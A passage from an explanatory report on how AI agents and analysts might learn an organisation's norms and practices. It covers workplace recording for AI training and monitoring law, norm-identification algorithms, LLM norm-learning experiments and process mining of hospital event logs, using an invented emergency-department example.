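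Measurements without context can also mislead managers. *As workplace surveillance grows* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers counted and timed her appointments, then told her to see patients more quickly. She often worked through interpreters because some of her patients spoke limited English. Managers cannot tell from appointment lengths alone why some appointments are long.

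The best-documented case of an employer recording staff to train AI agents is Meta, which in April 2026 announced software that would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' work computers (The Next Web, *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*). A spokesperson told LeadDev that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as navigating dropdown menus (*Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026). This goal is narrower than describing a social practice, because an agent could learn from such data how to operate a hospital's scheduling system without learning when a doctor would ignore it.

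More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition to end the company's programme of recording their activity as data for AI, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They objected that they could not opt out and that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. When Meta introduced the software, it said in a statement carried by the radio station WFMD that safeguards protected sensitive content and that it used the data for no other purpose. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a permanent exclusion, as Hale reports in *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026).

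Some employees also feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements, and an internal memo gave them reason to. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta's chief technology officer described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

Later in June, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. It said that taking part would be optional if the programme returned. Business Standard notes that Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data, so the case does not show that such recordings improve agents. It is good evidence that an employer can lose its staff's trust by recording them without giving them a choice.

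### Consent and monitoring law

Observation also needs a legal basis, and the rules depend on the country. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to notes and recordings that identify staff. Employers usually need a legal basis other than consent, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Employers must also collect no more data than their purpose requires, and must write an impact assessment before any monitoring that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A recording of a hospital screen will also contain patients' health data, which has stricter protection. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which represent employees, the right to decide jointly with the employer on technical devices that monitor behaviour or performance.

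*Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) reports that California has passed four laws on technology at work. One bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict workers' emotional states. Another stops them from leaving decisions about discipline or dismissal entirely to AI. *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (California Farm Bureau, 2026), written from the employers' side, objects that the first law severely restricts tools for safety and management and that the second burdens low-risk uses. Lansing also discusses a report by a coalition of labour and research groups, which wants the law to go further and give workers a right to see and correct their data.

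The rules on emotion matter for describing practices because an angry look or an irritated voice can be a sanction. A human observer may note that a specialist sounded annoyed and ask about it later, but software that infers annoyance from her voice could break the Californian law. The EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work from data such as voices and faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

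Outside suppliers may also share the data they collect. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers recorded 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending workers' data to other companies. A hospital that records screens should check where the data goes before it starts recording.

Staff also have reason to worry about their own managers. Christensen and Hildebrandt warn that the people who describe a practice may not benefit from the description, and that managers can use it to hold them to account. Li and Zhao add that lasting records of who made which mistake discourage people from speaking openly. If a senior doctor is disciplined because her telephone calls appear in an observer's notes, her colleagues will make their calls out of the observer's hearing. A hospital can reduce this risk by letting staff refuse or pause observation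 without penalty, keeping names out of the notes, and promising in writing not to use the notes for discipline. Staff should also see the description before their managers do.

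## Inferring norms from observed behaviour

An observer's notes record what people did, but often not whether anybody required it. Suppose junior doctors in an emergency department contact specialists forty times by filing a formal request and never by telephone. The hospital may forbid telephoning, or the doctors may lack the specialists' numbers, find the form easier, or copy each other. Anyone compiling norms from such notes therefore has to decide whether using the form is a norm or only a strategy. Computer scientists call this problem norm identification and have written several algorithms for it. They have tested these almost entirely on simulated agents whose norms they chose themselves, which makes the results easy to score, but the tests show little about how the algorithms would perform on a ward.

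### Rules that fit the same behaviour

Any record of behaviour fits more than one rule. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a traveller who can get from *a* to *d* only through *b* or *c*. A ban on going from *a* to *b* has the same effect as a duty to go from *a* to *c*, so watching the traveller cannot show which rule applies. The same is true of "junior doctors must file a request" and "junior doctors must not telephone" while those are the only two ways to reach a specialist. If the hospital introduces a messaging app, only the duty to file a request rules out using it.

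An agent can also mistake a habit for a norm. Researchers who simulate groups of agents usually say that a norm has emerged once a set share of the group behaves in a certain way, and the share they choose ranges from 35% to 100%, according to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). By that definition, taking a coffee break at 10.30 could be a norm, and an agent might report a nurse for taking hers at 11.00. Mistaking a norm for a habit is worse, because an agent that took the ban on junior doctors' diagnoses for a habit might pass one of those diagnoses on to a patient.

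### Working backwards from a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, take sanctions as the thing that distinguishes a norm from a mere regularity. Their algorithm waits for a sanction and then searches the events that came before it. It assumes that the observing agent can recognise a sanction, such as a shout or a shake of the head, without knowing the reason for it. The agent then works as follows:

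1. It records who does what, in order.
2. When one agent sanctions another, it extracts the last few events before the sanction, for example the last three.
3. It calculates how many of these short sequences contain each event, and drops the events that fall below a threshold.
4. It combines the remaining events into longer sequences and applies the threshold again, because the offence may be a combination of actions or the same action done twice.
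5. It asks another agent nearby whether each remaining candidate really is a norm.

The paper's worked example is a park where some visitors object to litter. The observing agent has ten sequences of three events, each ending in a sanction. Littering and eating both occur in all ten sequences, and moving around occurs in four. A threshold of 50% leaves four candidate norms: a ban on eating, a ban on littering, a ban on eating then littering, and a ban on littering then eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only the last.

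Counting narrows the choice of norm but cannot settle it, so the agent has to ask. This is partly because the algorithm ignores people who were not sanctioned. If a visitor ate a sandwich, put the wrapper in a bin and heard no complaint, that would be good evidence that the park allows eating.

In a simulation by Savarimuthu and colleagues, four of 100 agents punished littering. The whole group had learned the norm by round 7 when agents could check a candidate norm with anyone who already knew it, compared with round 91 when they could ask only the four punishers. The researchers acknowledge that an agent might lie when asked. Hospital staff probably learn many rules second-hand too, though they can pass on a mistaken one.

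Inferring obligations takes a different search from inferring prohibitions, because people violate an obligation by failing to act. In the invented notes on a consultation, the secretary told the doctor, "You could have warned me." The doctor had just telephoned a neurologist and ordered a scan, so an algorithm looking for prohibited actions would flag the call or the scan as the violation. To find the missing warning, it would have to compare consultations that ended in a complaint with similar ones that did not.

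Because the agent relies on sanctions, it can also lose norms when nobody enforces them. In another simulation, the last punisher left one of four parks at about round 463, and by round 560 no agent there still held a norm. Some agents had moved away, newcomers had no sanctions to learn from, and others deleted norms that they no longer saw anyone enforce. But sanctions can also be absent because everybody obeys the norm. If junior doctors obey a ban on giving diagnoses, a hospital may go for years without reprimanding one for breaking it.

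### Looking for what people avoid

An algorithm that learns norms from people obeying them would avoid this problem. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020, first presented in 2013) describes one that needs no sanctions. The algorithm's inputs are records of people pursuing goals and a plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal. Oren and Meneguzzi assume that everyone observed uses the same library, that a program can work out which plan a person is following, and, in the basic version, that nobody breaks a norm.

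For each record, the program identifies the person's goal and plan. Everything the person did becomes a possible obligation, and the program rules it out as a prohibition. It then generates every other plan that leads from the same starting point to the same goal. Anything in those plans that the person did not do becomes a possible prohibition. After each record, it updates two lists:

possible obligations ← possible obligations ∩ things done this time

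possible prohibitions ← (possible prohibitions ∪ things avoided this time) \ things ever done

The program keeps an action on its list of obligations only if people do it every time they pursue a particular goal. It keeps an action on its list of prohibitions only if somebody could have done it and nobody ever has. Oren and Meneguzzi use the example of a rule against passing through London on any journey. If people fly from Aberdeen to Paris by various routes but never through London, the program lists London as prohibited.

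People may avoid London only because it is expensive, even if no norm forbids going there. In the emergency department, the program would correctly find that a check-up must come before a second opinion. But if the plan library included emailing a specialist, and nobody did so for acute patients because email is slow, the program would list email as forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that some of the obligations it finds may be conventions, which people follow because they have no alternative or because the alternatives suit them less. They planned to filter these out in later work.

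A single breach is also a problem, because one skipped check-up would permanently remove that obligation. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each candidate norm and keeps those whose ratio of supporting to opposing evidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 20, for example, 99 consultations with a check-up would outweigh one without. This tolerates breaches, but it again defines a norm as whatever enough people do.

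Oren and Meneguzzi report no detailed evaluation. They mention an unpublished trial of a simpler version of their method on a simulated road network. The simpler version found the norms when every driver complied, but produced many false obligations when given only a few journeys.

### Weighing candidate norms by probability

Both algorithms work best at an extreme, one where people often break norms and get caught, the other where they hardly ever do. Cranefield and colleagues, who include Oren, Meneguzzi and Savarimuthu, combine the two kinds of evidence using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new data. For every candidate norm, their program keeps the odds that the norm exists, compared with there being no norm at all. After each observation, it calculates

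new odds = old odds × P(observation if the norm exists) / P(observation if there is no norm)

In this invented example, junior doctors can reach a specialist by form or by telephone. If there is no norm, they are equally likely to use either. If a norm requires the form, 95% of them use it. There are many conceivable norms and most don't exist, so the odds that this one exists start at 1 to 1,000. Each form observed multiplies those odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and each telephone call multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

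| Observations | Odds that the norm exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 forms | 0.61 to 1 | 38% |
| 10 forms, then 1 call | 0.061 to 1 | 6% |
| 14 forms and 1 call | 0.80 to 1 | 44% |
| 16 forms, no calls | 29 to 1 | 97% |

One call therefore cancels the evidence from between three and four forms. The starting odds matter a lot. If they had been 1 to 10, perhaps because a nurse had mentioned such a rule, ten forms would have raised the probability to 98%. The assumed rate of compliance matters too. If only 70% of doctors obeyed the norm, each form would multiply the odds by 1.4 and each call by 0.6, and the observer would need to see many more consultations.

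The published program does the same with whole journeys across a map. It needs a list of candidate norms, the routes available for each journey, and an estimate of how often agents comply. A norm gains support when travellers keep to the routes it permits, and gains more support if the norm rules out most of the alternatives.

Sanctions are separate evidence. The program needs the chance that somebody notices a breach, that they then object, and that somebody objects for no good reason. Cranefield and colleagues set these at 99%, 99% and 1%. At those values, an objection immediately after a supposed breach multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, while silence divides them by about 50. Hospital staff are less vigilant. If they noticed half of all breaches and objected to a tenth of those, an objection would multiply the odds by only about 6, and silence would lower them by 5%.

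Cranefield and colleagues tested the program on a map of 35 places with seven real norms, which it had to find among nearly two thousand candidates. An agent then planned its journeys according to the most probable norms, usually the top 18. In the table, precision is the share of its journeys that broke no real norm, and recall is the share of permitted journeys that it would make. The figures are averages after 20 observations.

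| Method | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian comparison | 65% | 96% | 67% | 85% |
| Mining events before sanctions | 45% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Plan recognition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The older methods did badly because they ruled out nearly every journey that the real norms allowed. The comparison may have favoured the Bayesian program, since the real norms came from the same formal language as its candidates, and Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch. They argue that the comparison is still valid because it scored behaviour rather than the wording of the norms. The Bayesian method was clearly the best of the three, but a precision of 65% still means that about one in three of the journeys it allowed broke a norm, which would be unacceptable in a hospital.

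### Searching a grammar of norms

The Bayesian program can compare only the norms on its list. Real norms often have conditions and exceptions, such as "a junior doctor must file a request, unless the patient is getting worse, in which case a nurse may telephone", and nobody could list every combination in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. The grammar can nest conditions without limit, so it can generate infinitely many norms.

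The program also gives each norm a starting probability. The possibility that there is no norm gets 50%. Short conditions are more probable than long ones, and general terms such as "any colour" are more probable than specific ones. As a result, the program rates a simple norm as more probable than a complicated one that explains the observations equally well.

To search this endless set, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, a kind of guided random walk:

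1. It generates a random norm from the grammar.
2. It picks a random part of that norm, such as a colour or a whole condition, and replaces it with a newly generated part.
3. It compares the two versions, considering both how well each explains the observations and how probable each was to begin with. It always accepts a clearly better version and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that it doesn't get stuck.
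4. It repeats this thousands of times and then selects either the norm it visited most often or the one with the highest calculated probability.

The test used a simulated robot arm that clears five coloured blocks into three zones. Without a norm, a block can go into any zone, so each choice has a probability of one third. If a norm leaves only one zone open, an obedient robot chooses it every time. The program needs an estimate of how often the robot disregards norms, and Cranefield and Dhiman assumed it had one. The real norm was fairly complicated. After the robot put a red block in zone 1, the next block had to go in zone 2, except that square blocks could go in zone 3.

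The program ranked this norm or an equivalent one as the most probable when the robot disregarded norms up to about a quarter of the time. When the robot disobeyed more often, "no norm" was sometimes the better explanation. An agent that adopted the most frequently visited norm still behaved well, with a precision between 77% and 98% across all levels of disobedience. On the map with 35 places, the new program was about as good as the older Bayesian one when breaches were rare and slightly worse when they were common.

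These are the most encouraging results of the four methods, but they come from one real norm with three trials at each level of disobedience. The random walks had also not converged. A standard statistic that should fall towards 1 as they get longer rose from 1.05 to 1.24. Cranefield and Dhiman conclude that the program finds the best candidate well, but that estimating the probabilities accurately may need longer runs.

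The robot task also shows that different rules can produce the same behaviour. A ban on putting green squares in zone 1 was equivalent to a ban on putting any green block there, because the only green block was square. Another problem for a hospital version would be that somebody has to write the grammar. If it has no term for whether a doctor has met the specialist, the program cannot discover that acquaintance matters, however many consultations it analyses.

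### What language models copy

An LLM doesn't need a formal grammar and might be able to learn a group's norms just by taking part. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 arbitrary norms, chosen so that no model could have learned them in training. Some required a symbol or a phrase, such as a star or "Great question!" at the beginning. Others replaced an ordinary word with an invented one, such as "drendal" for "and".

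Two established agents followed one of these norms while discussing difficult multiple-choice questions. A newcomer, run by a smaller and weaker model, could improve its answers by reading theirs. But whenever its message broke the norm, they withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." Nobody told the newcomer what the norm was. It mostly watched at first, then took part more and more over fifty questions.

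This kind of sanction is realistic. Wynn and colleagues point out that people often enforce norms through silence, avoidance or exclusion, without explaining what somebody did wrong. A specialist may stop answering a junior doctor's calls and not say why.

Giving the newcomer a memory of its last ten discussions was not enough. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model from Anthropic. They then added a separate module that rewrote each message before the newcomer sent it, in four versions:

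- **Direct edit** makes the message resemble the established agents' conversations, without stating a rule.
- **Infer and edit** writes down the supposed norm and then applies it.
- **Theory of mind** keeps track of what each agent seems to believe and expect.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with those that led to a refusal.

All four helped, but unevenly. When Google's Gemma 4 31B ran the module, messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano. Inserting a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard. Some differences had no obvious explanation. With one combination of model and module, the newcomer followed a norm to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same norm with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. Success apparently depended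 partly on how easily the model produced a particular word, as well as on whether it had understood what the others enforced.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal quirks that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these quirks as well as the norm, whereas a newcomer with good judgement would have learned only the norm. The better they followed the norm, the more quirks they copied. In one case, the module correctly inferred that messages needed a lightning-bolt symbol, but the rule it wrote also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind and contrastive modules, which give more weight to sanctions, reduced the copying but did not eliminate it.

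Children also copy pointless actions, which psychologists call over-imitation, but earlier studies found that they do so less when copying has a drawback. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its module both knew about the limit. Performance fell in nearly every combination. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest module model, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

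An agent learning from two senior doctors could mistake a personal habit for a norm. If both doctors give the scan result at the start of a call, and one also always asks after the specialist's children, the agent might list both behaviours as requirements in its description of the practice.

The experiment had no human participants, so the comparison with children relies on other researchers' studies. The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a very small model. The established agents were GPT-5 Nano, and Claude Sonnet appeared only in the memory test. The results are good evidence that copying can look like learning a norm, but this choice of models makes them weaker evidence about the best current models.

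*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothes shop, where six to ten agents, including the newcomer, are subject to one of 50 arbitrary norms. These determine, for example, which door to leave by, when to move, what shape a queue should take or who may sit where. A red cross appears over any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own task, watch the others and write down what it believes the norm is. It must then act on that belief in new situations, without further learning.

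The best model completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of trials. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they made poor use of other agents' behaviour and the sanctions those agents received. Training did little to improve how well they learned from others. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to describe a practice, because an observer on a hospital ward learns mostly from what happens to other people. An agent that learns only from its own sanctions has to break the hospital's rules to discover them.

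### Separating norms from habits

Better models would not remove the underlying problem, because some records lack the information needed to identify a norm. Suppose the observer in the invented example considers a third possibility, that junior doctors use the form 95% of the time out of habit. The norm and the habit predict the same behaviour, so each form multiplies the odds of a norm over a habit by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, and observing more forms would not change those odds. The earlier calculation compared the norm only with random choice, and real doctors rarely choose at random.

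A breach is much more informative, provided the observer sees what happens next. Suppose that when a junior doctor does telephone, somebody objects 30% of the time if there is a norm and 1% of the time if there is only a habit. One objection then multiplies the odds of a norm by 30. A call that nobody objects to multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.7, so it takes about ten such calls to cancel one objection. These numbers are invented too, but the calculation shows why an observer should note how people react to every exception, even when they don't react at all. One objection may still reflect a personal dislike, so it helps to see who else objects.

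Observing people in varied circumstances also helps distinguish norms from habits, because habits tend to depend on convenience. The observer could watch what junior doctors do when the request system is slow, or when they already know the specialist. If they start telephoning, they probably used the form because it was easier. A norm is more likely if they wait twenty minutes for the system with a telephone beside them. Li and colleagues applied this idea in their tests by making the shortest route to each goal break the norm. This evidence is not conclusive for people, because they also break real norms under enough pressure, like the man speeding to the hospital with his partner.

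The quickest way to learn a norm is usually to ask about it. Savarimuthu and colleagues have their agents infer candidate norms first and ask afterwards, partly because a specific question is easier to answer than a request for all the rules. In a hospital, an agent could ask a junior doctor "Would anyone mind if you telephoned?" and then ask a specialist, since any objection would come from the specialist. They also suggest that an agent could test a suspected norm by breaking it and waiting for a reaction, which is harmless in a simulated park but not in an emergency department.

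Until somebody answers, the agent can file the form itself, since obeying a norm that doesn't exist usually does little harm, but it should not correct a junior doctor who telephones instead. If the patient is acutely ill and the form would cause a delay, filing it is no longer the cautious choice, and the agent should ask a senior doctor at once.

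## Reading practices from organisational records

An organisation's records can help a compiler decide what to ask. They cover far more occasions than anyone could watch, and staff did not change their behaviour because a compiler was in the room. But people keep records for purposes such as billing and legal protection, so each kind shows only part of a practice. An emergency department might have these:

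| Record | What it shows best | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Order, timing and who did what | Reasons, and anything done by telephone or face to face |
| Policies and manuals | Stated norms | What staff actually do |
| Messages and tickets | Exceptions, and the reasons for them | Ordinary days, when nobody had anything to report |
| Organisation charts | Formal roles and reporting lines | Who asks whom for help |

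### Building an event log

An event log is a record of which activity happened in which case, when and by whom. Process mining uses such logs to work out how an organisation operates and to check that against its rules. Most tools need at least a case, an activity and a time for each event, as van der Aalst explains in *Process Mining*. A case corresponds to an instance of a practice, such as one patient's visit. In this invented extract, triage is a nurse's quick assessment of how urgently a patient needs care:

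| Case | Activity | Time | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 31 | Arrival | 14.02 | Secretary |
| Visit 31 | Triage | 14.09 | Nurse 1 |
| Visit 32 | Arrival | 14.11 | Secretary |
| Visit 32 | Doctor | 14.15 | Doctor 2 |
| Visit 31 | Doctor | 14.31 | Doctor 1 |
| Visit 32 | Triage | 14.40 | Nurse 1 |

Sorting the rows by visit gives one sequence for each patient. In visit 31 the patient went from triage to the doctor, and in visit 32 from the doctor to triage.

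An analyst first has to collect the events, which are usually scattered over many database tables, and decide what counts as a case. Treating each patient's visit as a separate case hides the time that the senior doctor's telephone call takes from other work. When a neurologist leaves a scheduled patient to see an acute one, the event belongs to both visits. Van der Aalst describes object-centric logs, in which one event can refer to any number of people or things. Most techniques need a single case for each event, and converting the log for them can distort it. If the cases are patient visits, a meeting about six patients becomes six meetings, and cleaning a room disappears because it involves no patient. If the analyst uses the neurologist as the case instead, check-ups of two different patients can look like one check-up done twice.

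Timestamps also need checking. In a widely used log from a Dutch academic hospital, 85% of events have the same timestamp as the event before, because the system often stored only the date. Van der Aalst reports a figure of 30% for another public log, which covers patients with sepsis. Events that share a timestamp may not be listed in the order they happened.

A log can also show the wrong person. When the head nurse at Herlev Hospital received patients and left the secretary to register them later, a log would probably have shown the secretary's name and the time of registration.

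### Counting which activity follows which

Suppose the department's log covers 100 emergency visits. In 80, triage comes directly before the patient sees the doctor. In 15 the order is reversed, and in 5 there is no triage. Every visit starts with an arrival and ends with a treatment plan.

The simplest model of this log is a directly-follows graph, which has an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever comes immediately after the first. Most commercial tools draw one as soon as they load a log. Arrows run both ways between triage and the doctor, so the graph allows a patient to go back and forth ten times, though no patient did. Van der Aalst illustrates the problem with a pizza that gets three toppings in any order. The toppings can go on in six orders, but the graph allows infinitely many sequences, including one with ten servings of each topping. Other notations avoid this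 by marking activities as parallel, meaning that they all happen, in any order.

Some early discovery algorithms required a log without errors. One wrongly recorded visit in which the doctor came first would have stopped them from concluding that triage leads to the doctor, even if thousands of others supported it. Weijters, van der Aalst and Alves de Medeiros, in *Process Mining with the HeuristicsMiner Algorithm*, use frequencies instead. If |A > B| is the number of times that A comes directly before B, the strength of the link from A to B is

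(|A > B| − |B > A|) / (|A > B| + |B > A| + 1)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 to the denominator lowers the score when there are few observations. If A comes directly before B five times and the reverse never happens, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. With fifty observations it is 50/51, or 0.98. Adding one reversed case to those fifty lowers it only to 49/52, or 0.94.

For triage and the doctor, the score is

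(80 − 15) / (80 + 15 + 1) = 65/96 ≈ 0.68

The other links in the invented log are all stronger:

| Link | Times in this order | Times reversed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to triage | 80 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Arrival to doctor | 20 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Triage to doctor | 80 | 15 | 0.68 |
| Triage to treatment plan | 15 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Doctor to treatment plan | 85 | 0 | 0.99 |

To build a model, the program starts with the strongest link into and out of each activity. The strongest link into the doctor comes from arrival, and the strongest link out of triage goes to the treatment plan. The first version therefore has no arrow from triage to the doctor and shows two separate routes from arrival to the plan, although four in five patients had triage first.

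The analyst can add weaker links by lowering the program's thresholds. Weijters and colleagues do this in an example with 30 cases, one of which skips the middle of the process. They put that case in as an error, but they point out that with a real log nobody would know whether it was an error or a rare pattern. In the example of the 100 visits, the looser settings they use to include it would also restore the arrow from triage to the doctor, so the same visits support two different plan patterns, depending on the settings.

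More data would not help, because the score measures how consistent the order is, and a compiler needs to know why it varies. With 800 visits in the usual order and 150 reversed, the score would still be 0.68.

### Checking how well the log fits

Conformance checking compares a log with a model. One way is to replay each case on the model, as van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen describe in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*. In a Petri net, a common kind of model, an activity can happen only when every place that leads into it holds a token. Completing triage puts a token in the place that leads into the doctor's examination. If the log records the examination before triage, that place is still empty when the program replays the examination, so the program marks a deviation there.

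A model that requires triage and then the doctor fits 80 of the 100 visits. A model that requires both, in either order, fits 95. The directly-follows graph fits all 100, but only because it permits so much, including the endless loop. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a model unless the model also rules out behaviour that does not happen.

Checking single rules can be more informative than checking a whole sequence. The condition and response rules in Christensen and Hildebrandt's hospital model suit this well. The condition "no doctor before triage" holds in 80 visits, while the response "triage must follow arrival at some point" holds in 95. Staff seem to think every patient should have triage but seem less strict about when it happens.

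Van der Aalst explains that a deviation from the model is undesired behaviour if managers wrote the model as a norm, but only an exception if a program derived it from the most common cases. He adds that a small share of the variants often covers 80% of cases, and that a model of just those cases is often easy to create. But he warns against discarding the other 20%, which contain most of the variants and often most of the problems. A practice description also needs these cases because they are likely to contain the workarounds.

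### Fifteen patients who saw the doctor first

The log cannot show whether the 15 reversed visits are errors, emergencies or an accepted workaround. Each explanation would leave other traces in the records and lead to a different description:

| Explanation | Other signs in the records | What the description should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse did triage first but entered it late | Several triage entries saved within a minute | Triage comes first |
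| The patients were emergencies | Arrival by ambulance, high urgency | Triage comes first, with an exception for emergencies |
| Doctors start early when triage has a queue | Busy hours, patients who were not urgent | A norm that triage comes first, and a strategy of starting early when there is a queue |
| Someone forgot triage and did it afterwards | No clear pattern, perhaps an incident report | Triage comes first, and staff sometimes break the rule |

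The 15 visits could also be a mixture. The five visits without triage are just as unclear, since a nurse may have assessed those patients without recording it.

The analyst can narrow down the explanations by checking when the reversed visits began. Suppose 40% of all patients arrive during busy hours, but 12 of the 15 reversed visits began then. If busy hours made no difference, the chance of finding 12 or more would be only about 1 in 500. Such a pattern would count against random mistakes, but it would fit late entry as well as it fits the workaround, because busy nurses may also postpone their paperwork.

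A log also does not record what staff knew or intended. *A process mining-based analysis of business process work-arounds* (Outmazgin and Soffer, 2014) defines workarounds as deliberate departures from required procedures by employees who know those procedures. A new doctor who had never heard of the triage rule would leave the same log entries as a senior doctor who chose to ignore it.

People can also deviate from a protocol deliberately, as an exception, without making the deviation part of the protocol. In *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song give the example of hospital staff who, under time pressure, reverse the usual order of taking an X-ray and removing a drain.

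Somebody therefore has to ask the staff, and the interviewer can use the log to ask about a particular visit: "On Tuesday at 14.15 you saw this patient before triage. What was happening?" The interviewer can pick a few visits from each of the three groups. This works better than asking only about the most recent visit, because there is an 80% chance that it followed the usual order.

### Finding roles from who hands work to whom

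Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song count a handover of work whenever one person's activity in a case directly follows another person's. Adding up the handovers gives a network of who passes work to whom. They built such networks for a Dutch public works department with about 1,000 staff, using a log of about 5,000 invoices and more than 33,000 events, and discussed the results with its managers.

To identify roles, analysts instead count how often each person performs each activity. In a small example by Weijters and colleagues, only John and Sue perform the first activity, only Pete and Clare perform the last, and four people share the work in between, which suggests three roles. Mike and Carol do the same work, but Mike always works with John and Carol always with Sue. They probably have the same role but different working relationships, though the example's five cases are far too few to be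 sure.

In the emergency department, the network could reveal the telephone calls indirectly. If a neurologist's examination often follows a senior doctor's with no request form between them, the two probably made contact in a way that the system did not record. If this happens with only two of the senior doctors, the compiler knows whom to interview. But a missing link is only weak evidence that two people do not work together. Van der Aalst, Reijers and Song point out that two people who often work together may not appear together in a log because one of them was on sabbatical.

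Organisation charts help to interpret the result. A chart might show that the neurologist reports to the head of neurology and has no formal connection with the emergency department, while the log shows weekly handovers between them. The chart is the better source for who has the authority to give an instruction and the log for who works with whom, but neither shows whether the neurologist welcomes the calls.

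Analysts can study the network without knowing who anyone is, because replacing names with codes doesn't change its structure. Van der Aalst and colleagues recommend hiding identities where possible and telling employees if anyone uses the log to monitor their performance. But in a department with two neurologists, colleagues could easily guess which one a code refers to.

### Detecting workarounds automatically

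Analysts used to look for workarounds by comparing variants of a process by hand. *Machine learning in business process management*, a systematic review from 2024, describes programs that do part of this work. Some are neural networks that learn what ordinary cases look like and flag the rest, even when the analyst does not know the field. But a flagged case may not be a workaround, and the networks may miss workarounds that are common enough to look ordinary.

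Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes*, trained a neural network to recognise particular types of workaround. They tested it on four real event logs and report that it performed well. It did best on processes with few variations and many different activities, as an earlier version had on three public logs in *Detecting Workarounds in Business Processes* (Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). Emergency departments have many activities but also a lot of variation, so the method would probably do worse there. For the 2022 test, the researchers inserted artificial workarounds into the logs. The test therefore shows that the network can find patterns somebody has already described, but it provides little evidence that the network can find workarounds nobody knows about yet.

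Even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms if workarounds were rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 1,000 consultations involve a workaround, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of ordinary consultations. It would flag 18 workarounds and 49 ordinary consultations, so nearly three in four of its alarms would be false. Someone would therefore need to ask about each flagged case before treating it as a workaround.

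LLMs can use knowledge from outside the log. *Detecting Undesired Process Behavior by Means of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that gives an LLM information about the log and examples of desired and undesired behaviour from similar processes, then has it examine each case separately. This could help a hospital without written procedures, but it could also apply another hospital's rules, and the LLM might then flag an order of work that is acceptable locally.

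Official models commonly leave out some procedures, which makes records harder to interpret. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a study of a small or medium-sized company, found that incomplete official models made workarounds harder to detect with process mining, and that people still had to interpret the output. If the emergency department's official model does not mention ambulance patients, a conformance check will flag every ambulance patient who goes straight to a doctor.

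Combining records with other methods is therefore more promising. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used mixed methods to detect nurses' workarounds in a Dutch hospital. Earlier research on healthcare workarounds had relied on interviews and observation alone. Logs also have an advantage over short fieldwork, because they can show how a workaround develops. *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds* (Van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues, 2024) followed ten healthcare workarounds over time and found that some remained stable, while others changed suddenly, temporarily or continuously. Workers seemed to adopt them to meet their own needs, not because one person's discovery had spread through the group. If the senior doctors' telephone calls began in the same way, each doctor may have a different reason for calling, and an interview with one of them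 would not explain the others' calls.

Whether an agent should copy a workaround is a separate decision from whether the workaround exists.

### Extracting rules from policies

Policies and manuals already contain norms in words, so the task is to find them, separate them and keep their conditions intact. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, use an LLM to divide documents into "process atoms", each containing a single rule. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, which makes process-management software. For the emergency department, an atom might look like this (the policy is invented):

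- **Name:** Triage before the doctor
- **Source:** Emergency department policy, section 2
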